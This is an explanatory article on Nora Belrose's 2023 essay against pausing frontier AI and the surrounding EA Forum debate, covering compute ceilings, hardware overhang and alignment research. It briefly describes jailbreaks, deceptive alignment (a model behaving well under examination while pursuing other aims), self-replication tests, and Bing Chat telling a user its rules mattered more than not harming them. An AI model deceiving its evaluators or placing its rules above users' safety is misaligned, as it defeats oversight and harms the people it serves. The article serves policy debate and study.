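# Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" and the 2023 debate on pausing AI

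## The essay, the debate and what each side meant by a pause

Nora Belrose published "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" on 16 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Belrose was then head of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The essay argues against lobbying governments to halt the training of the most capable AI models. Belrose argued that such a pause would make a catastrophe more likely in three ways. It would lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended. It would worsen research on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than existing ones. And it would push development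 underground or into countries with looser rules.

The essay was part of an organised debate on the EA Forum, where it drew 167 comments, twice as many as any other entry, according to the forum's index of the posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's (2023) summary of the debate, quotes one participant, David Manheim, who thought afterwards that many opponents of a pause had argued against something other than what its supporters wanted.

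Nearly everyone in the debate used "pause" to mean a halt, by agreement or by law, to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. It did not mean withdrawing existing chatbots. The halt would apply to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time. Because capability is hard to predict before training, most proposals set the limit in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A legal limit on training compute is called a compute ceiling. People disagreed about the length and scope of a pause, and used the word for both a six-month truce between companies and a worldwide ban lasting decades.

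### The open letter and the debate series

The demand had reached the public six months earlier in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard of proof was a much larger demand than the short halt, and the field had little prospect of meeting it in six months. The signatories also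 asked for new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm that AI causes.

The laboratories did not pause, and on 8 September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a series of posts on whether people should keep pressing them to. He based the format loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which invited authors answer one another's essays. Manheim, Belrose and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy would post first, all on the same day. Other authors would follow, one a day, and Alexander, a widely read blogger, would write the conclusion. Eleven people agreed to take part, as individuals rather than for their employers. They included the activist Holly Elmore, a researcher at a major AI laboratory who wrote anonymously, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long known for its pessimism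 about alignment.

Alexander noted that all the participants thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world. They disagreed mostly in their forecasts, a point Manheim credited Belrose with persuading him of. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause and people who expected it to go badly wanted one, but their values differed little. The participants did not debate each other much. Most of them, in Alexander's words, "posted their manifesto and went home", and the comments under Belrose's essay were the exception.

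### How Belrose's argument fits together

Belrose begins by placing the burden of proof on those who want a pause. She argues that governments do not halt most new technologies, so anyone who wants to halt this one must show that the benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh the drawbacks. The burden matters because almost every claim about a pause in 2023 was a guess, and when the guesses are evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses. But manufacturers of new medicines must show that they are safe before selling them, and Elmore wanted much the same rule for frontier models. Whether AI should be treated like a new medicine depends on how dangerous it is, and the two sides disagreed about that.

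All three predicted failures rest on the idea that researchers align a model by watching how it behaves, finding a fault, choosing a remedy and looking again. A pause would stop this loop at GPT-4, which Belrose thought researchers could already align fairly well. A fast takeoff, a rapid and discontinuous rise in capability, would leave too little time to complete the loop even once, and Belrose thought almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from this scenario. Laboratories working illegally would carry out the loop less carefully. Belrose was also optimistic about the loop in ordinary conditions, arguing that neural networks are "white boxes" whose internals their developers can fully read and change.

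The anonymous researcher shared some of Belrose's worries about a pause but did not see why the case against it needed optimism about alignment. The researcher argued that a policy should be judged against the alternative, and that someone could favour either one whether they thought alignment was easy or hard. This seems only partly right, because if alignment is going well, the extra time from a pause is worth less and its side effects matter more.

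Belrose then distinguishes the ideal pause, which advocates would choose if they could impose any policy, from the pause that existing governments would probably enact if the lobbying succeeded. Belrose expects the realistic version to exclude some countries and not to restrict research on better chips. This is a fair way to judge a lobbying campaign, because its organisers are responsible for the policy they are likely to get. But it does not assess the policy they ask for, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still want a well-designed global treaty.

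Belrose later added a note to close that gap, giving two reasons for opposing a pause that are each meant to stand alone: a global pause that achieves what its advocates want is unlikely ever to happen, and it would be harmful on balance even if it did, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. An opponent who shows that a global treaty is feasible must therefore still answer the claim about tyranny.

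### Five kinds of pause

Alexander found some agreement about how a pause would work. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those using more training compute than GPT-4, and would either leave smaller models unrestricted or put them under an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips and applying the usual diplomatic pressure. Participants disagreed about whether to pause, when to start and how long to continue, and Alexander sorted them into five camps.

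Alexander used "simple pause" to mean what the open letter requested, which was to stop for six months or some longer fixed period and then resume. Many participants had signed the letter, but nobody in the debate argued for a simple pause. By Alexander's account, the letter was a compromise, and people had signed it to show support for one or another of the stronger positions behind it. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. After the pause, the situation would be the same as before, except that chips would have improved (the problem of hardware overhang) and less careful developers would have caught up.

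Whether even a short pause seemed sensible depended on how likely one thought AI was to go well without it. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, called a voluntary, temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea", though far too small to change the odds of survival much. In the comments, Manheim sided with Belrose against short pauses. He argued that companies that know a halt will last six months will keep building data centres and preparing data, then train the larger model when it ends. Using made-up numbers, he said that someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of controlling AI after three years of steady progress should not trade it for a 10 per cent chance after a two-year pause and an eighteen-month rush. Bensinger did not accept the 50 per cent. He thought that if smarter-than-human AI were three years away, humanity would almost certainly fail whether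 or not progress was steady, and a six-month pause would at least give governments more time in which they might act.

A surgical pause would start just before AI becomes dangerous and end just before a rival catches up. It would start that late because alignment research goes better with more advanced models to experiment on. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. A leading laboratory could do this alone by using its lead to work on safety. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is.

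The anonymous researcher proposed a conditional pause as a way to identify when AI was about to become dangerous. Regulators would test each new model for particular dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to stop until it could show that the associated risk would not arise. For example, a model might cross the threshold for copying itself and continuing to run without human help if it completed 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks with 80 per cent reliability. The researcher expected such a rule to win wider support than a flat ban, since most people can agree not to build a visibly dangerous system and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The rule might also last longer, because evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. However, a flat ban is easier to explain and harder to game. A conditional pause also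 depends heavily on the tests, and fails if a model can do something dangerous that nobody thought to test for.

Manheim and Larsen argued for a regulatory pause, which would last until a competent authority existed to decide what may proceed. David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, rejected an immediate temporary halt because no one could monitor or enforce it. He also rejected a halt by one company or country because it would favour the least responsible developers. He wanted a multilateral agreement that sorted future models into those banned, those needing approval and those free to go ahead. Countries would start at once by registering models larger than GPT-3. They would also pass laws under which, from 2025, no one could train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and approved it. The moratorium on any dangerous type of model would have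 no end date, but experts could relax it as they became confident that the type was safe. Opponents and supporters alike tended to confuse this indefinite moratorium with a permanent one.

Larsen said he was not calling for a pause in 2023. He thought a six-month halt would merely delay training runs while companies stockpiled chips, and a one-year halt would slow progress slightly and end in a jump. He wanted to build the capacity to stop, first through a US agency that could see who held large computing clusters, license the most advanced models and order an emergency shutdown, and later through an international body that could do the same across borders. He also explained why a regulator would have to keep lowering any ceiling on compute. In his illustration, better algorithms divide the compute needed to build a dangerous system by about 2.5 every year, so a ceiling that was just low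 enough when lawmakers set it would be nearly a hundred times too high five years later (2.5^5 ≈ 98).

Regulation of this kind assumes that a regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Alexander used this assumption to separate support for regulation from support for a total stop. Some researchers fear deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under examination while pursuing some other aim, and some fear systems so capable that even testing them would be unsafe. People who expect either problem see little use in inspections. Bensinger was the plainest advocate of a total stop. He wrote that humanity was "radically unprepared on a technical level", and in the comments he called for governments to enforce a global pause of several decades. He did not much care whether careful or careless laboratories got ahead in the meantime, since he expected neither to be able to control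 what they built. Alexander thought a total stop might delay dangerous AI for a few decades, until better chips and algorithms made it possible on ordinary computers.

The remaining camp wanted no pause, and Belrose was its main advocate. Matthew Barnett, who feared an indefinite pause, and Quintin Pope, who feared the concentration of power, were close to this camp but not quite part of it.

### Elmore's case for asking the public

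Holly Elmore's 20 September entry is more about campaigning than policy design, and Alexander read it as assuming a total stop. Elmore supported a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models until it was safe to proceed, and argued that the way to get one was to ask ordinary voters to support it.

People worried about AI had until then worked almost entirely on what campaigners call the inside game of taking jobs at AI companies, advising officials and doing technical research. They had neglected the outside game of protests, petitions and public pressure. Elmore thought the two worked best together and took an example from animal welfare, where companies are readier to sign modest commitments with a polite organisation when a more confrontational one might break into their farms and film the conditions. Elmore cited abolition, votes for women and the campaign against drunk driving as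 evidence that public advocacy can change laws, but granted that cause and effect are hard to prove in such cases. The moment also seemed right because ChatGPT had made it possible to discuss the risk and polls showed support for a pause. In YouGov polling after the open letter, between 58 and 61 per cent of American adults supported one, depending on the wording, though a replication by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent.

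These figures are American, but Elmore's pause has to be global. Belrose had pointed out that opinion on AI varies widely between countries and that China's public is among the most optimistic. Majority support in the United States could persuade the US government to back a pause, which would matter a great deal because the country has the leading laboratories, but it isn't evidence that other countries would agree to one.

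Elmore preferred "pause" to "regulate" or "align" partly because a slogan has to stay clear when repeated by people who have not read the policy papers. "Regulate AI" can mean many incompatible things and "align AI" needs a long explanation, whereas "pause AI" is hard to misread in a harmful way. Calling for a pause also moves the burden of proof to the companies, where Elmore thought it belonged, and covers concerns about job losses and misinformation as well as extinction. In Elmore's view, campaigners need not settle the details, because legislatures would rewrite them anyway; their job is to show that the public wants a pause. Elmore also saw the slowness of government as an advantage, because the goal was a delay of a few years, and US federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment.

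Elmore conceded that the issue might become partisan, and that a pause could end in a jump in capabilities if algorithms kept improving. The suggested remedy for the jump was to raise the permitted compute in small scheduled steps. But Elmore opposed waiting for exactly the right moment to pause, because nobody knows where the last safe stopping point lies and stopping one step short of disaster leaves no room for error. Campaign organisers also can't time a pause, since they don't know how long it will take to win one.

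The anonymous researcher replied that mass pressure would make things worse, because laboratories and politicians would put their effort into safety work that looks good to the public instead of work that is useful, and a crowd would inevitably demand the crude version of a pause. The point about laboratories has some weight because the researcher works in one. But it depends on companies doing the useful work when left to themselves, which Elmore doubted from the start.

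In an email that Alexander printed as a footnote, Elmore also objected that his distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one came too much from opponents of a pause. According to Elmore, most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one, which might give alignment research time to succeed or governments time to build effective regulation, and would at least keep people alive if alignment proved impossible. The complaint is a good one, since Alexander himself had found that almost nobody supported a "mere" pause, and the open letter had asked for regulators as well as the six months. Later appeals have dropped the fixed term. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, now with more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for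 doing it.

Elmore went on to found PauseAI US. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* profile, the group seeks an international treaty to pause frontier development until there is representative oversight and further work can proceed safely. In *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe*, a WXXI public-television interview from March 2026, Elmore argued that a treaty could control hardware and verify compliance because almost every step in the advanced-chip supply chain has a single capable company and the largest data centres are visible from space. Elmore took the nuclear treaties as a model and said the moratorium on human cloning showed that countries can renounce something before it does harm.

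Elmore became more critical of the inside game, which the 2023 entry had treated as a partner, though one too friendly with industry. In 2026 Elmore told WXXI that safety researchers at AI companies deserved no praise at all, because the money, the friendships and the excitement of the work change the people who go in to change the company. Persuading the public had turned out easier than expected. Elmore said people "basically" get it, and the programme's host cited a Pew survey in which only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society. But people who dislike AI may not vote for a treaty to halt it, and Elmore could not name any likely presidential candidate for 2028 who was talking about stopping AI.

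## Would a pause end in a sudden jump in capability?

Elmore conceded that a pause might end in a jump in capability, and Belrose considered this risk one of the strongest reasons against a pause. The open letter did not ask chipmakers to stop designing better chips, and Belrose thought governments would find it much harder to halt chip development than training, because the processors that train AI models (GPUs) also go into consumer electronics and have many commercial and scientific uses. Computing power would therefore keep getting cheaper during a pause, while the law kept developers from spending the savings on larger models. When the pause ended, they could use all of the improvement at once. Belrose feared that the sudden release of this unused computing power, known as the hardware overhang, could set off a fast takeoff.

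The argument assumes that progress would otherwise be gradual, and Belrose gave two main reasons to think so. First, a neural network's capability rises as a power law in its training compute, so returns on further compute diminish fairly sharply. Second, a re-analysis of "emergent" abilities, which some researchers had reported as appearing suddenly as models grew, found that they improved gradually when scored with a better metric. For example, a test that gives marks only for a perfect answer to a long sum will show a leap even if the model has been getting steadily more digits right. If progress is gradual, each model is only modestly stronger than the one before, and developers can use the older, well-tested model to help align the newer one.

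But the power law also counts against the overhang argument. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, a sudden supply of it does too. The danger therefore depends on how much compute would build up during a pause.

### How much computing power a pause would store up

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, the only two cases Belrose worked out. It would buy about 1.15 times as much after six months, the length of pause the open letter asked for, and about 1.7 times as much after two years. More recent estimates put the improvement nearer 1.4 times a year, which would raise the ten-year figure to about 29 and leave the six-month figure below 1.2.

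For comparison, *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of training compute on the forum LessWrong, estimates that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both trained in 2024, possibly used 3 × 10^26 FLOP each. That is fifteen times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, with no pause in between. After a ten-year pause, cheaper chips would therefore allow a sudden increase in training compute about as large as the industry's increase over those two years. After a six-month pause, the hardware gain would be too small to matter.

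But the formula leaves out spending, which has mattered more than chip prices. According to the same analysis, the raw computing power of the largest training systems grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026. At that rate, a developer that stopped for two years would fall behind its expected course by a factor of about 12.6, with cheaper chips accounting for a factor of only 1.7. Most of the rest comes from companies paying for larger clusters. If they kept building data centres during a pause, as Manheim expected in a short one, the jump could be several times larger than Belrose's numbers imply.

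*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a later LessWrong essay, argues that all the inputs to AI progress respond to demand, so a company that cannot train better models has less reason to buy chips. One commenter replied that demand for inference, the running of finished models, would keep growing, which seems likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. A company could move chips from serving customers to training on the day a pause ended.

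It is less clear that anyone could quickly get much more than that. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, renting existing chips takes almost no time, but a customer can readily rent only enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, well below GPT-4. Investment on the scale of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build from scratch. The LessWrong essay treated the chip shortage of its time as very strong evidence against a sharp jump. The commenter answered that Nvidia, which then had a near-monopoly on AI chips, had an interest in keeping them scarce. This may explain part of the shortage, but not how a developer would get around it after a pause.

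In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) imagined a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress, looked for other technologies that had leapt ahead after a similar interruption, and found none. A commenter on the site of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during an interruption. Progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. This is a good objection, so the lack of precedents is only weak evidence against an overhang.

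Governments could also lift a pause gradually. Belrose thought this would help only in part, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause. If a ten-year pause were followed by a five-year phase-out, a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end of the fifteenth year as at the start. Developers would gain all of that increase in the last five years, at a rate of about 2.3 times a year instead of the usual 1.3. The industry increased total training compute faster than that from 2022 to 2026. Belrose also doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule once rival countries began to catch up, and Barnett thought fear of the jump might stop governments from ending the pause at all.

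### Why better algorithms are a different problem

The overhang in Belrose's essay consists of hardware, though summaries often include better algorithms too. Algorithms don't build up unused under a compute ceiling as chips do, because a developer who finds a more efficient way to train a model can use it immediately on a model below the ceiling. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after two years a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. If the government then raises the ceiling tenfold, developers get ten times more compute, just as they would have without the better algorithms. Those algorithms have already had most of their effect by then, because they weakened the pause by letting developers train more capable models under the ceiling.

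Belrose did notice that hardware progress would also let existing models keep improving during a pause, even if nobody trained a new one. Language models do better when they can try many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper chips make this more affordable.

How fast the ceiling weakens depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that pace vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of between about three and four times a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) put the gain at about six times a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for reductions in the compute needed to match a capability level that someone else has already reached. At three times a year, a model that once needed ten times the permitted compute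 would fit under a fixed ceiling after a little over two years. At six times, this would take about fifteen months, and at sixty times, less than seven months. The highest figures are for catching up, so they are a better guide to how soon followers could match an existing model than to how fast the leaders would advance.

A true algorithmic overhang is possible if some methods work only in very large models, or if the limit applies to something other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), laboratories would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A developer at the limit could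 not use a better pretraining method to go past it, but could save the method for later. Anthropic raised this problem in its response, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), saying that laboratories could spend the time at a limit finding better ways to train.

Capability can also rise under a limit on loss. Lorica notes that OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149 against 127, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Thomas Larsen, one of the debate's opening authors, and his colleagues Lifland and Westover concluded in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a loss limit lasting at least a few months would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

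### Stein-Perlman's case for a high ceiling

Zach Stein-Perlman gave the longest response to the overhang argument, in the comments on Belrose's essay, in the debate entry *How to think about slowing AI* and in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. He argued that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly (or developers find a way around it) and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. If they resume progress at the old rate, a two-year pause leaves them two years behind, with no jump in capability.

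Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere in between, and suggested asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better after a run of 10^27. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, talent and research tools that lead to more progress, and a pause would interrupt all of these. The price of compute also didn't seem to limit the largest runs, since in 2023 nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one. Some later models cost far less. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

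The best part of Stein-Perlman's reply was the argument that a pause's effects depend on how high the ceiling on training compute is. Suppose that without a pause, powerful AI would arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10^30 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^23, far below GPT-4, would cause several of the problems Belrose predicted, because many people could afford to break it and other countries could soon overtake those that obeyed it. A ceiling of 10^28 would be much harder to evade and would still delay powerful AI. Developers would eventually build powerful AI without exceeding the ceiling, by improving their algorithms and giving finished models more computing power to run on. If governments kept the ceiling in place until then, nobody would suddenly use the hardware accumulated during the pause for a much larger training run.

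Stein-Perlman therefore agreed with Belrose that low ceilings were misguided, and concluded that a pause should have a high one. Since nobody knows whether 10^30 FLOP is the right figure, the rule should also work if that guess is wrong. One possibility was a ceiling that began around 10^26 in 2023 and doubled every year. It would reach about 1.3 × 10^28 in 2030, roughly a hundredth of the compute in the example. It would also rise faster than chips get cheaper, so falling prices alone would not create an overhang, although growing budgets could. Another commenter noted that a developer might get around the ceiling by training a hundred specialised models at 10^28 FLOP each and connecting them, using 10^30 in all. A regulator could limit how many runs near the ceiling each developer may do, but would then have to detect developers who used shell companies to exceed the limit.

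Belrose replied that slowing AI down in general was more reasonable than a moratorium and harder to argue against, and that the overhang problem would still apply but be less severe. This is a significant concession, because some supporters of a pause, including Elmore, were open to such gradual limits.

Stein-Perlman and Belrose were closer on a short moratorium in the United States alone. Stein-Perlman thought it would slightly delay dangerous AI but then speed up progress later, when models are more powerful and time for safety work is more valuable. But Stein-Perlman was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment and more hopeful that research on current models would carry over to powerful ones, and so would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay.

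### What a ceiling of 10^26 would have stopped

Later figures allow a rough test of a ceiling fixed at 10^26 FLOP. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, if the estimate of 3 × 10^26 is right. It would not have stopped most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that these took less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of them had advanced the frontier. In the discussion under a 2026 post in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable models and probably Claude Opus 5.5 were above the ceiling, and several earlier Opus models below it. A fixed ceiling would have stopped some of the strongest models and let through others not far behind. It might have stopped even fewer in practice, since developers would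 have tried harder to use less compute if the law had required it.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. McCandlish was discussing oversight rather than a ban, but a ban with the same threshold would miss the same models.

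Stein-Perlman's rising ceiling would have stopped even less. It would have stood at 2 × 10^26 by 2024 and 4 × 10^26 by 2025, delaying GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 by about a year. Nesov puts a run that Anthropic has voluntarily postponed to January 2027 at around 1.5 × 10^27, just under that year's limit of 1.6 × 10^27. The ceiling would restrain a developer who fully used the largest data centre planned for 2026, which *Slowdown After 2028* expected to support runs of about 4 × 10^27. Apart from that case, this version of a pause avoids a large overhang partly because it would have held back little so far.

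Belrose's premise that progress is gradual unless a pause disturbs it also looks weaker than it did in 2023. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, with no pause beforehand. This falls short of the discontinuity Belrose feared, because the decline has continued over months and OpenAI measured it only on text from its own codebase. But if capability is rising at anything like that rate, developers have much less time to examine one model before the next arrives.

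McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Stein-Perlman similarly argued in 2023 that because AI progress speeds up AI progress, takeoff would be faster than it seemed even without a pause, and a pause would make it worse by less than one would naively think. The jump after a pause should therefore be compared with this acceleration, not with the smooth progress Belrose expected. But if the acceleration comes mainly from better algorithms, a ceiling on training compute would do little to slow it. Governments that wanted to prevent a fast takeoff would also have to restrict research on algorithms.

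## Would a pause make alignment research worse?

Belrose worried that a sudden jump in capability would leave researchers no time to find and correct a model's faults. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a pause would also damage this work while it lasted. Belrose claimed that alignment research needs ever stronger models to test ideas on, so a halt at GPT-4's level would hold the research back. Belrose also claimed that alignment was already going well, so there was little to gain from a pause. A reader can accept either claim without the other, and they fit together less well than they seem to. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if alignment is going well, damage to alignment research matters less.

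### What researchers could still learn from GPT-4

Engineers improve software and cars by seeing what goes wrong. Belrose thought the same was true of AI, and that researchers confined to GPT-4 would have few faults left to learn from.

Belrose added that alignment research and capability research are almost inseparable. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. RLHF made language models better behaved and more useful. A law that stopped one kind of research might therefore stop the other.

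Belrose cited the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as historical evidence, calling them the last "pause". Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose thought this work achieved very little and spread misleading ideas. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them. In the comments, Tom McGrath, who had studied what the game-playing system AlphaZero learned, took a similar view of the early research and said he would trade ten years of pre-2018 research for one year of current progress.

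Zach Furman agreed that the older research had probably helped less, but he thought this was because early researchers did not know what kind of system would lead to powerful AI. By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so he thought lessons from GPT-4 should carry over at least partly to its successors. Chris Leong noted that very few people had worked on alignment in the earlier period, and thought there were plenty of experiments to run on existing models. Belrose replied that the early years were "a cautionary tale" and that research during a pause would not literally go back to pure theory, but its quality would be considerably lower.

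Greg Colbourn guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply enough experiments for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of empirical work. He had good reason to think the number was large, because interpretability researchers were still trying to decipher models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. A stronger model would be of little use to them until they had made more progress on the older ones.

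A stronger model is more useful to people looking for faults that weaker models do not have. Aaron Scher summarised Anthropic's case for working at the frontier: many dangers appear only in powerful systems, some safety methods work only on them, and researchers need to see whether a remedy still works as models grow. Nick Laing answered that this was a reason to give safety researchers the best existing model, but did not see why it was a reason to build a better one. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who was weakly against a pause, expected reinforcement learning to be much more central to future systems than it was to GPT-4. This has been true of later models such as OpenAI's o3, and research confined to GPT-4 would probably have missed some of the problems that such training brings.

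A pause could make alignment research worse without leaving the world less prepared. Jack Malde pointed out that a pause would also halt capability research, so alignment research would not fall further behind. If a year of research on GPT-4 were worth only a fifth of a year spent on steadily improving models, a five-year pause would still give researchers the equivalent of one ordinary year before the next generation of models arrived. It would also allow five years to work out standards and regulations, which Malde thought could be very important in reducing the risk.

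This calculation assumes that capabilities stand still during a pause. If algorithms keep improving, or other countries keep developing AI, alignment researchers fall behind. The pause may also end in a jump in capabilities, so that researchers lose more time with strong models than they gained with weak ones. The feedback-loop argument therefore depends on Belrose's other two predictions to show that a pause would do harm. Belrose may have agreed. In the comments, Belrose ranked the effect on alignment research last among the effects of an enforced global pause, behind tyranny and fast takeoff, and conceded that it might be positive.

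### The quarrel over the older research

Belrose's account of the years before GPT-3 drew some of the most detailed criticism, much of it about sources. Belrose wrote that researchers now widely saw Stuart Russell's work on assistance games, which began in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. In an assistance game, the AI system has to work out what a person wants while helping that person get it, rather than being given a fixed goal. Belrose cited a review by Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, and comments by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

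Daniel Filan followed the links and found that neither supported the claim. Shah's review even described a paper that applied a similar idea using deep learning. Shah then replied in the thread that the essay had misrepresented the review. In Shah's view, alignment requires both deciding what an AI system should do and getting it to do that. Assistance games address the first problem and deep learning the second, so researchers can use them together. Shah considered the second problem more pressing and had mostly stopped working on assistance games. Shah therefore accepted being described as "mildly against" them, but did not accept the claim that they were irrelevant.

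Turner did agree with Belrose. Filan asked him and posted his answer, that assistance games were "mostly irrelevant, yeah, with moderate confidence". So Belrose was right about one of the two researchers, though the cited evidence didn't show it. Belrose later republished the essay on LessWrong with a milder claim, that people were still pursuing assistance games but had not significantly integrated them into modern systems, and still cited both Shah and Turner. Work on assistance games has continued. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of an overview of alignment research, lists several papers, including one by Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and others on solving such games at scale.

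Belrose and Filan had a similar dispute about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI. Belrose said that Bostrom had mostly assumed programmers would write an AI system's values by hand, whereas modern systems learn values from human text. Filan replied that the book discusses systems that learn values and that its main argument does not depend on hand-written ones. Belrose knew of that discussion but thought Bostrom had imagined something closer to assistance games than to a language model. The republished essay argues more narrowly that language models' skill at common-sense reasoning casts doubt on Bostrom's view that specifying values is the fundamental difficulty.

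Belrose also cited MIRI's admission that its research had failed. Byrnes thought part of the post Belrose linked to was facetious, and that MIRI had partly wound down one undisclosed programme while continuing others. Rafael Harth objected that if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, MIRI was likely to fail, so its failure is not strong evidence that alignment is easier than MIRI thought. The failure also doesn't show that the newer methods work.

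These corrections most weaken the charge that theory had misled the field. Another commenter, RobertM, checked the sources for that charge and found that none of them supported it. The dispute largely leaves standing the more modest claim that researchers learn faster when they have capable models to experiment on.

### Was GPT-4 already aligned?

Belrose's optimism rested partly on what developers had achieved by 2023. They had used RLHF to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This method seemed likely to reduce the need for human ratings, a benefit that will matter more when models produce work that people cannot easily judge.

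The obvious counterexample was the jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into producing something its developers have forbidden. Belrose argued that jailbreaks show a lack of robustness, not a lack of alignment. The essay borrows a definition from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, who calls an assistant aligned if it is trying its hardest to do what its operator wants. Such an assistant can still make mistakes, and a clever liar can still fool it. By this standard, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. Too much resistance to manipulation might even be harmful, because a model could start treating its users as enemies. Microsoft's Bing Chat had told one user, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

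The distinction helps in deciding what to fix, but jailbreaks can still be harmful. One commenter objected that if a single malicious person could turn a superhuman system against humanity, it would not matter whether the system had been aligned beforehand. Another, Max H, thought no model of the time could act independently enough to threaten anyone, so GPT-4's good behavior was weak evidence about systems that could.

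Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. On that estimate, even a pause that removed the whole risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points, and fairly small side effects could outweigh that benefit. Someone who puts the risk at 40 per cent, as Scher did for AI doom in general, could accept much larger side effects.

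### The white box argument

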